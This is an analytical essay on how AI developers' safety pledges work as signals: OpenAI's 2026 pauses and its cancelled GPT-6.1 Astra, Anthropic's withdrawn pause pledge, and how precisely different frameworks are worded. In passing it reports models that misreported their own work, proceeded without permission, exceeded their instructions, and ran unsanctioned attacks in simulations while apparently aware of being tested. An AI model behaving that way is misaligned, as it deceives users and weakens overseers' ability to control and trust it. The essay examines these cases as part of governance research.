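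OpenAI's posts show that it paused several things for different reasons. The August 7 post, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), covers only the work on Astra, while the August 18 post describes a wider slowdown. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported a further pause in late September. Reinforcement learning, listed in the table, is a training stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

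| What OpenAI paused | Reason it gave | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face | Until each type of work had safer arrangements |
| Internal work on Astra that lacked the new security controls | Possible Critical hacking abilities | Much of it was still paused on August 18 |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The attack and the evidence about Astra | Two weeks |
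| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Still on hold on August 18 |
| Training of its most advanced models, in late September | AI agents that had exceeded their instructions | Until OpenAI is "confident" that it has additional safeguards |

Only the pause in Astra work clearly follows from the Preparedness Framework. Once a model reaches the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI stopped the work on August 7, when it couldn't rule out that level, and confirmed the rating on September 1. OpenAI therefore kept its promise and acted somewhat earlier than a strict reading required.

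OpenAI did not present the two-week training pause as a requirement of its framework. In its August 18 post, it cited the attack on Hugging Face as well as the evidence about Astra, and said it needs a broader approach than the current framework. It also seems to have postponed the largest run rather than stopped it partway. Saying that OpenAI paused a training run under its framework is therefore misleading, although what it found when applying the framework was one of its reasons for the pause.

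Outsiders cannot easily judge the cost of the pauses. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, with stronger protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026). Altman had said the training pause would affect releases further in the future, but OpenAI had not given dates for those, so outsiders cannot tell how late they are.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to hurry. The Yicai article reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was above $11.5 billion, and that some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. A pause costs a company more when it is trying to catch up, so it is better evidence of what the company cares about.

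But the same article describes sceptics who wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. A company can publish the same announcement whether its model is dangerous or just disappointing, so the announcement alone is weak evidence of which it is.

The release of Astra raises a similar difficulty. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would give only a handful of partners the model's most advanced hacking capabilities. OpenAI regards cyberdefense sales as a critical source of revenue, so it gave up potential sales by limiting access. But a company indifferent to safety might have done the same, because an attack carried out with Astra could have ruined that business, and scarce early access attracts large customers.

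### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to follow Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had cancelled the release. The new model was better at completing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor on two tests of alignment. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

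Scrapping Astra 6.1 was costly. OpenAI had to hold its annual developer conference the next day without its new flagship model, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). But OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model, so much of what it had spent on training was not wasted. It also released two smaller models, GPT-6.1 Sol and later GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

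The next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Customers therefore got a new flagship two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could not be sure in September that the delay would be so short, so it may have expected to lose more than it did.

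An indifferent company might still have made the same choice. Let *R* be what a company gains by releasing a flawed model now instead of waiting for a better one, and *L* what it expects to lose if it does, through angry customers and lawsuits. Let *H* be the harm to other people and *w* the weight the company gives to that harm. It will hold the model back if

*L* + *wH* > *R*.

An indifferent company has a *w* of zero, so it holds the model back only if *L* is greater than *R*. Suppose *R* is 100, *H* is 200, and a careful company has a *w* of 0.25. If *L* is 60, the indifferent company releases the model, while the careful one counts a total loss of 60 + 0.25 × 200 = 110 and holds it back. If *L* is 120, both hold it back, and outsiders can't tell them apart. Outsiders also can't tell them apart if *L* is 60 but a replacement is only weeks away, so that *R* is 40, because both companies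 again hold the model back.

For GPT-6.1 Astra, *L* was probably large. Businesses don't want a model that misreports its own work, and after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI had reason to fear another incident. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He was supporting OpenAI, but his comparison also shows why the decision is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, since a carmaker has good commercial reasons to keep such a car off the road.

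OpenAI also kept selling the original Astra. On the day the news broke, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that this model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson notes that the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Withdrawing a model that customers already use would have cost OpenAI much more than cancelling a launch.

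A company might also withhold a model to make its technology sound more powerful. Jackson expected people to accuse OpenAI of this, but pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its own delay two months later, so investors may not always react that way. The details OpenAI gave are better evidence against the accusation, because a company trying to promote its technology would have little reason to report dishonesty towards users.

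OpenAI was also probably not keeping a promise when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its Preparedness Framework concentrates on dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and making biological weapons. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the model instead fell short on honesty and on staying within its instructions. OpenAI had said in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but it did not say how much, so few outsiders would have called an October release a breach.

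The lack of a clear promise makes OpenAI's decision to withhold the model somewhat more informative about its type. When breaking a promise would bring a heavy penalty, a company may keep it only to avoid that penalty. OpenAI faced little penalty, so it must have had another reason, probably both concern for the public and fear of a damaging product failure. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the decision but said there needs to be a way to determine how companies make such choices.

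### Whether to ask for commitments at all

If a company's conduct is better evidence than its promises, asking for promises may be a mistake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that stating a commitment to behave ethically cannot on its own signal ethical intent.

The argument starts from a simple game. One player sees whether a coin landed heads or tails and sends one of two messages. The other sees only the message and has to guess how the coin landed. Neither message means anything at first, but if correct guesses reward both players, they will eventually settle on one message for heads and the other for tails. The messages acquire meaning because the sender uses them consistently. Players can reach this result without planning it, by trial and error or by copying what has worked for others.

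A safety pledge gets its meaning in the same way. Suppose half of all AI companies are careful and all of these publish a safety framework, while only one in five careless companies does. A company with a framework then has an 83% chance of being careful. If customers and regulators start to expect a framework, the other careless companies will publish one too, and the chance falls to 50%, so having a framework no longer helps distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Rosenstock similarly warns that when people know which signals are rewarded, the signals can stop indicating the behaviour they stood for.

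On Rosenstock's account, outsiders can learn from anything a company visibly does or fails to do, even if the company never intended it as a signal. They should also ask how hard each signal is to fake. By that standard a framework ranks low, while a cancelled launch ranks higher because the company loses sales. Rosenstock acknowledges, however, that a company may be unable to send costly signals and still compete.

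This is a good argument against treating a pledge as proof of character, but people also ask for commitments for other reasons. A large enough penalty for breach would make even an indifferent company keep its pledge, and in Martin's model a smaller penalty still helps distinguish indifferent companies from others.

Commitments also make conduct easier to interpret. Outsiders struggle to classify the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra because they don't know what OpenAI would have done if the model had been slightly more honest or the launch slightly more valuable. If OpenAI had announced in the spring that it would not release any model that deceived users more often than its predecessor, outsiders could have compared the decision with that rule. The pause in Astra work is easier to assess because OpenAI had written down in advance what it would require at the Critical level.

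A rule is useful in this way only if outsiders can see whether the company followed it. Deception scores come from the company's own tests, so it could choose an easier test or not publish the result. It could also change the rule before it became inconvenient, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

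## Anthropic's pause commitment and the price of withdrawing it

Anthropic's pledge to pause offers a rare chance to look for audience costs in the AI industry. The company announced the pledge in September 2023, its employees defended it publicly, and the company withdrew it on February 24, 2026. Several audiences could have punished Anthropic for the withdrawal, and the record gives some idea of which ones did.

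### The pledge of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modelled on US government rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each higher level required stronger security and stricter controls on use. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

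The policy also set out how a pause would work. Anthropic would test its models every three months and whenever their *effective compute*, which counts better training methods as well as computing power, had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test turned out to be too cautious, the company could replace it, update the policy and resume training. Otherwise it had to wait until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed the danger level, the company would restrict access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and decide whether to delete them.

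Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Doing so would have reduced the temptation to break the pledge, but outsiders could not check whether the company kept this promise.

Leaders in international crises seldom make threats this specific. Anthropic also drew attention to its commitment to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to a British government proposal, it called the commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

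### How the escape clause widened

Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* had an escape clause. Anthropic replaced it with a broader one in the policy's second version, in October 2024.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic might loosen its rules | In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent | When another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world |
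| Why loosening them could be justified | AI would help to stop the catastrophe | Anthropic would add little to the existing risk |
| What Anthropic would do | Consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate |

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it would not count other companies' models when judging how much danger its own models added, because doing so could start a race to the bottom. The 2024 clause reverses part of that reasoning, since a careless competitor could release Anthropic from its promise.

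Few readers would have noticed the change, because Anthropic put the new clause in a footnote and left it out of the list of notable changes at the end of the document. Anthropic wrote in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling itself "a public commitment".

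Anthropic also reported in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of its tests, and not designed the tests in one area to give the required safety margin. It judged that these minor lapses had not made its models much less safe. In the new version of its policy, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the lapses, but outsiders depended on the company to learn of them, and it could respond to a breach by relaxing the rule.

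### What employees told outsiders

The company's employees often described the pledge in firmer terms than its text did. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, published an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects this exchange and many others.

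Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. These were mostly private conversations, so others can't check his account. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, has conceded much of it. He wrote that many employees, himself included, had presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they proved to be, and that this was poor judgement.

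Hubinger says he meant only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that they would never move. Thomas agrees that people have read too much into Hubinger's comment. Still, someone who heard these assurances in 2023 would have had good reason to expect a pause if the safeguards fell behind. Hubinger thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 its probability stood at about zero.

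### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, was a complete rewrite. The table compares it with the version it replaced.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release without adequate safeguards, unless the escape clause applied | No general duty to pause, and a promise to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
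| Safeguards already in use | Level 3 protections | The same protections or better ones |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | Required, but mostly undefined | Mostly recommended for the whole industry |
| Safety goals | Followed from the danger levels | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |
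| Oversight | A responsible scaling officer, a channel for staff to report breaches, and a yearly outside check on procedure | All of these, plus outside review of risk reports in narrow circumstances |

Anthropic justified the change mainly by arguing that the danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also said that its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and no company could achieve alone the security that the most dangerous models would need.

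Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which careful developers fall behind careless ones, had not yet happened. It withdrew the pledge because it expected to be tempted to break it.

On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them. Anthropic dropped that obligation in version 3.0 and kept only a higher threshold.

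Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a somewhat different account. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before joining Anthropic, and says he never saw a voluntary pause as one of their main goals. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards and to give governments practices they could later turn into law. He regards the first policy as a draft to improve on, and regrets that people treated it as sacred. But he admits that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to the mast, and that the company was responsible for this.

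Karnofsky also thinks the old pledge put pressure on Anthropic's staff to conclude that a model had not crossed a higher threshold, because declaring that it had might have forced the company to stop work for years. He doesn't think they gave in. But hand-tying has this problem whenever the promiser also decides whether the condition has been met, because a larger penalty for breaking the promise also increases the incentive to find that the promise does not apply.

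### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval, and it seems to have followed that procedure. Its critics have not shown that it broke the pause rule by training or releasing a model while the rule was in force. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic broke its promises, and that people had relied on them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, wrote that the company and its staff had benefited from the commitments by using them to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He disputed the point about voluntary measures, because he thinks the company intended its example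 to make regulation more likely.

Karnofsky has said he is surprised by how few specific examples he has seen of people who made important decisions because of the pledge. His challenge is reasonable, since it is much easier to say that people relied on a promise than to show it. But people who relied on the pledge by deciding not to act, for example by not campaigning for stricter laws, would leave little evidence.

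Anthropic followed its own procedure for amending the policy, but it still went back on what it had led people to expect. In 2023 it wrote that most updates would be incremental, and it mentioned a substantial loosening only as a response to an extreme emergency. Karnofsky is right that the policy always had an escape clause, but the 2023 clause did not cover ordinary competition. A company that can rewrite a pledge whenever it becomes inconvenient is bound only if rewriting it has bad consequences for the company. If nobody may object to the rewriting, the pledge was cheap talk from the start, and Anthropic's employees were wrong to call it a commitment.

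In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, say their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker pledge without the new reporting. They became more positive after studying the details. They value the risk reports and the roadmap, although Anthropic still mostly assesses its own work.

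Williams and Freund compared three options for a company that could not finish its safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the pledge openly and explain why. The second option would tempt the company to understate the risk it was adding. They preferred the third, which Anthropic chose. Losing the pledge also troubled them less because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

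### Press and researchers

The press mostly presented the change as a retreat. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and The Wall Street Journal wrote in its headline that the company "Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". Futurism suggested that Anthropic might be following OpenAI away from its founding principles. According to a TIME article quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, Anthropic's leaders had for years touted the promise as evidence that they would withstand commercial pressure. The coverage embarrassed the company, but it does lasting harm only if it leads someone to treat the company differently.

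Some people who follow AI safety closely now give Anthropic's commitments less weight. Mowshowitz treats them as statements of intent and wants the company's employees to stop using the word "committed". When Thomas used the word to describe one of the new reporting rules, Habryka objected at once.

Withdrawing the pause commitment may have hurt Anthropic's ability to make believable promises more than its general reputation, as happened to the presidents in Levy and colleagues' experiment who broke a promise to stay out of a war.

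Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considers unworkable, but he still wants the company held to account for breaking a promise. His reaction is especially useful evidence because he objects to the inconsistency itself. Audience-cost theory depends on that kind of objection, and Snyder and Borghard could not clearly find it in international crises. But he and the others who reacted like this are a small group with an unusually strong interest in the subject.

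People who had never believed the pledge had no trust to withdraw. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever given the policy any credence. Such sceptics cannot punish a broken promise much, but they had not rewarded Anthropic for making it either.

Anthropic's withdrawal may also damage other developers' credibility. Mowshowitz reports that some observers now regard every AI company's safety commitments as worthless. A careful company that makes a similar pledge will find it harder to persuade anyone, although it did nothing wrong. Anthropic had no reason to consider that harm when it decided whether to withdraw its commitment.

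The change in February may have contributed to the later break between Anthropic and several prominent safety researchers, but by then there were many other reasons to criticise the company.

### Staff, customers, investors and governments

The reaction of Anthropic's staff is harder to observe. Thomas described "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the original policy, though he considers the new one an improvement. He also wrote that staff could read early discussion of such a change from January 2025, and near-final drafts for at least three months before the new policy was published. Anyone who objected had time to argue against it or leave quietly, so a count of resignations in the weeks after publication would miss much of the effect, and no one seems to have published such a count. People who decided not to apply for a job because of the change would be even harder to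 count.

Customers had little reason to punish Anthropic, because the pledge had threatened to delay products they wanted. The company's high revenue in the second quarter of 2026 shows that customers didn't leave in large numbers, though a few safety-minded ones may have left.

Investors don't seem to have been put off either. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) notes that the change came as the company secured $30 billion in new funding. But investors could have agreed to provide the money before they knew about the change, and many of them would gain if the company were less likely to pause development. Anthropic's shares did not yet trade publicly, so there was no share price reaction to examine. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it plausible that the pledge had once helped to attract safety-conscious investors, but could not confirm it.

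The Department of Defense was threatening Anthropic that same week, and Enterprise AI World put the threats and the policy change in the same headline. Anthropic had been drafting the change for months, which is evidence against the idea that the Pentagon forced it. The dispute makes the public reaction hard to measure, because Mowshowitz and other critics praised Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon while criticising it for dropping the pledge. The praise may have hidden part of the penalty.

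There is also no public sign that a government penalised Anthropic for the change. Anthropic described a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over safety. A government that wants faster AI development does not want to enforce a promise to slow down. Governments that require safety frameworks by law can enforce those laws instead, and Anthropic has a separate document for those duties.

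### Why the penalty did not hold the company

Audience costs depend on people noticing a broken promise. In this case they noticed because Anthropic had publicised the pledge and announced its withdrawal. The company could point to the escape clause and its right to amend the policy, but most journalists still treated the change as a broken or abandoned promise.

But the people who minded most had little power to punish the company. Researchers could write critical essays or decline to work there, but they had nothing comparable to an American voter's ability to vote against a president who made an empty threat. Customers, investors and the federal government had much more power over Anthropic, and most of them had little to gain from a pause.

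Anthropic's leaders withdrew the pledge knowing that critics would accuse them of breaking their word. They apparently expected the penalty, *a*, to be smaller than the gain from being free of the pledge, *g*. At the higher danger levels, *g* could have been very large, because a pause might have lasted for years.

The same pledge may have worked when it was easier to keep. Anthropic says the pledge pushed it to build filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put them into use with other level 3 protections in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. The company might have built the filters anyway. Still, a moderate penalty for breaking the pledge would have this effect, because it would be enough to make the company keep its easy promises but not its hardest ones.

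This is a single case with no comparison, so nobody knows how Anthropic would have fared if it had kept the pledge. As with leaders who back down, the withdrawals that outsiders can observe will tend to be those in which the penalty was low.

### Announcing the change early

Anthropic probably reduced the penalty by announcing the change before the pledge required it to pause. It could tell critics that it had not released a dangerous model in breach of its rules, and it gained some credit for honesty. Mowshowitz thanked the company for saying in advance that it would not keep its promises, and wrote that this showed more integrity than silently breaking them later. Williams and Freund also counted the openness in its favour.

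If Anthropic had waited, it would have had to rewrite the policy just as it released a model it could not show to be safe. Critics could then have pointed to a specific danger, and the company's explanation would have looked like an excuse. Karnofsky thought a last-minute change would also have encouraged other companies to abandon their own safeguards.

Suppose a company would lose 40 units of trust by announcing now that it is withdrawing a pledge, and 100 by breaking the pledge later. If there is a 70% chance that the pledge will ever force it to choose between keeping its word and breaking it, waiting has an expected loss of 70, so the company should withdraw now. Below the break-even point of 40%, it should wait. The calculation ignores whatever the company gains from the pledge in the meantime, which is a further reason to wait. An early withdrawal is therefore some evidence that the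 company expects the pledge to bind soon. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years.

Anthropic's explanation for the change may also have helped, as new information backed by experts did in Levy and colleagues' experiment. Williams and Freund had a role similar to the experts' because they accepted most of Anthropic's reasoning. But Karnofsky weakened the case that new information explained the change. He wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not newly discovered and that he mainly wanted to correct flaws in the policy's design.

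The announcement could also have come earlier. Staff were discussing such a change in January 2025, 13 months before the public heard of it, and the company published two more versions of the old policy in the meantime. Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved the change, as opposed to discussing it, only "very recently". But throughout those months, outsiders were relying on a pledge that some people at the company were trying to remove.

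Anthropic had released four more versions of the policy by July 2026. It has so far kept its new promise on reporting, publishing its second risk report on August 14, just within the six-month limit.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever pauses for an extended period and makes a real sacrifice by doing so.

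## Why firms avoid wording that could be held against them

Anthropic's 2023 pledge was specific enough for journalists to call its withdrawal a broken promise. Its replacement contains less that they could quote against the company, and most other large developers' frameworks are no clearer than the replacement. Wording matters because the penalty a firm should expect depends partly on whether people who learn what it did will agree that it broke its word.

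### What makes a breach plain

A promise is easy to check if it settles six points in advance:

- the trigger, or the event that brings the promise into force
- the action the firm must then take
- the deadline for deciding and acting
- the judge, who decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the firm has acted
- the exits, or circumstances that excuse the firm, which should be few and narrow
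- the report the firm must make, so that outsiders learn about the trigger at all

A firm can use any gap in a pledge to avoid acting on it. If the trigger is vague, the firm can say that the moment has not come, and if there is no deadline, it can say that it is still working on the problem. For AI models, it is especially important who judges whether the trigger has been met and what gets reported, because the trigger is usually a test result that only the company has seen.

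### Four rules from three companies

Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, the July 2026 version, contains one promise that anyone can check by looking at the dates: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months."

The same policy makes a much looser promise about delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release "as needed" until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

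Under the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 and later applied to Astra, if a model has Critical hacking abilities, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company may continue if the security of a dangerous model's weights reaches a recommended level, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate".

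The table gives each rule one point for every element it settles and half a point for a partial answer.

| | Anthropic: risk reports | Anthropic: delay when ahead | OpenAI: halt at Critical | Google DeepMind: security of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Yes: time since the last report | Partly: "clear evidence" about rivals | Yes: a published definition | Partly: "sufficient uplift" in cyberattacks |
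| Action | Yes: publish | Partly: delay "as needed" | Yes: halt development | Partly: reach a "recommended" level |
| Deadline | Yes: six months | No | No | No |
| Judge | Yes: anyone can check | Partly: company executives | Partly: company leaders, on internal advice | No: no named person or body |
| Narrow exit | Yes: none stated | No: ends when Anthropic thinks its lead has gone | Partly: ends when OpenAI has specified the safeguards | No: any security the company finds adequate |
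| Duty to report | Yes: the report itself | Partly: in a later risk report | Partly: results at a major release | No: it "aims" to tell governments in some cases |
| Points | 6 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 |

Some of these marks are debatable, but the companies are clearly more exact about publishing documents than about stopping work, as one would expect if they save binding language for promises that are easy to keep. OpenAI's halt rule is a partial exception.

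The points measure how easily outsiders could show a breach, but a company could still follow a vague rule very strictly. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that the new version is better overall, partly because it raises the security standard for models that people could misuse. The review also finds the governance section thin and accountability to outsiders limited.

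Firms can also escape any of these rules by amending them. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, and Anthropic's policy has had nine since September 2023. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it can change a rule without advance notice.

Outsiders might also never hear of a breach. If Anthropic confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell its board promptly, but it only "may" tell the public.

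### Rewriting OpenAI's rule

Even a fairly clear rule can leave a firm much discretion, as the Astra case showed. On August 7, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical abilities, it paused only the Astra work that lacked its new security controls.

That satisfied the framework's main text, but its table of danger levels requires a halt until the company has specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI could say that it specified them on August 7, when it published a list of stricter controls, but a critic could reply that a list of measures is not a standard. Axios reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development, so its readers would not have known about the stricter rule.

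A version that left less room might read:

> If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has Critical hacking abilities, it will stop all training and use of that model within 24 hours, except for tests that measure the danger. It will announce the stop within three days. Work will resume only after the outside evaluator named in this policy confirms in writing that the Critical safeguards listed here are in place. The only exception is a court order, which OpenAI will publish. Changes to this rule take effect six months after publication.

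This rule would have required all ordinary work on Astra to stop by August 8. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that some Astra training already met its new requirements while many other tasks remained paused. Unless the evaluator had approved that training, OpenAI would have been publicly admitting that it broke the rule.

But the training that continued may have been perfectly safe, in which case the rewritten rule would have stopped it for nothing.

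### A rule can turn out to be wrong

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues against binding wording mainly because a rule makes it harder for a company to do the right thing later if the people who wrote it foresaw the future badly. A rule written with good foresight makes it harder to do the wrong thing. The argument therefore favours loose wording only if companies foresee the future badly and cannot easily correct a bad rule.

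There is good evidence that firms are bad at predicting which protections they will need. Anthropic made early signs that a model could copy itself a trigger for level 3 protections. A year later, it concluded that those abilities did not need such protections and made them a prompt for further testing instead.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to define. One way to cross it is for AI to advance at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, if automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. This left unclear what would happen if AI tools greatly sped up research while other things slowed it down, so that the overall pace stayed the same. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this would not count. It was the second time in five months that the company had revised the threshold, which it admits "has proven difficult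 to operationalize".

A rule can also direct effort to the wrong place. Anthropic's level 3 security standard led the company to focus on preventing the theft of model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it took effort away from duller security work that would protect against more kinds of attack. He also expects staff who find a rule unreasonable to follow its letter and ignore its purpose.

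It is less clear that bad rules are hard to correct. Karnofsky says he pushed for the 2026 rewrite for about a year, but Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, the same month it put the level 3 protections into use. Its staff had disagreed about whether the security standard covered theft by skilled employees, and the amendment excluded those employees. Anthropic reasoned that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. That may be right, but a company that can narrow a standard just as it takes effect is unlikely to be stuck with a bad one.

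A company also weighs the two mistakes, holding back a safe model and releasing a harmful one, differently from the public. Suppose a strict rule would stop a safe model in three cases out of ten, costing the company 100 each time. Without the rule, the company would release a harmful model in one case out of ten, doing 1,000 of harm to other people. On average the rule costs the company 30 and prevents 100 of harm, so the public should want it. A fairly careful company that gives harm to others a quarter of the weight of its own losses counts that harm as only 25, which is less than 30, so it prefers to keep its discretion. It can be sincere about the dangers of rigid rules and still choose more flexibility than is good for everyone else.

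Clear wording can still be flexible. When one of Anthropic's risk reports describes a safeguard, the company must either keep the safeguard or report the change. A rule like this lets the company correct a mistake, and outsiders can still catch it making an unreported change.

### The temptation not to declare the danger

Karnofsky's other main worry is that the prospect of a long halt pushes staff to conclude that a model is safe. This worry is serious only if the company judges its own models and the evidence is unclear enough to support either conclusion, and both conditions usually hold.

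Suppose a company that declares a model has reached a danger level must accept a halt that costs it 60. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance that outsiders find out and it loses 200, which is an average loss of 40. Since 40 is less than 60, the company stays quiet. If the declaration required only safeguards costing 20, the company would make it. In this example, the softer rule makes the company more honest but restrains it less.

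OpenAI did declare Astra Critical, which is some evidence against the worry. But by the time it announced the rating on September 1, it had already decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and it had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28. The declaration no longer risked a long halt, so it was a weak test of whether OpenAI would have declared the danger if doing so had seriously set the company back.

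There are other remedies besides softening the consequences. If outsiders had a 40% chance of discovering the truth in the example, silence would cost 80 and the company would declare the danger even under the strict rule. An outside judge would also help. So would a trigger that applies when the company cannot rule out the danger, because unclear evidence would then count in favour of caution.

Such a trigger would also cause more false alarms, and the company would still choose which tests to run and when to adjust them. Google DeepMind, for example, sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may be nearing a danger level. If a model sets one off but the company judges that the danger is still distant, it may update the threshold. That is reasonable if the alarm was too sensitive, but a company could also do it because it disliked the result.

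### A penalty too small to persuade anyone

A company may also reason that clear wording would raise the expected penalty for breaking a pledge without making the pledge more believable. Suppose it would gain 100 by breaking the pledge and lose 100 if the public decided that it had broken its word. Outsiders have an even chance of finding out what it did. If they find out, the chance that they call it a breach is 40% with vague wording and 90% with clear wording, so clear wording raises the expected penalty from 20 to 45. Both are less than the gain of 100, so the company would break the pledge either way, and anyone who understands its position knows this.

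Quek's survey gives this argument some support, since small penalties for backing down did not make a threat more credible there.

But the same penalty would be large enough to enforce an easier promise. If the company would gain only 30 by breaking its promise, it would keep it under the clear wording but break it under the vague one. The argument therefore justifies vagueness only for the promises that are hardest to keep, such as a pause of unlimited length.

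Karnofsky's own experience supports this. He thinks Anthropic's policy worked best when it set ambitious but achievable goals, such as making its models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons. He expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to be enough to make staff pursue such goals. This is a reason to word moderate promises clearly, yet Anthropic says its roadmap goals are "not hard commitments" and allows itself to change them. It does promise to grade its progress in public and to try not to lower a goal just because it has failed to reach it.

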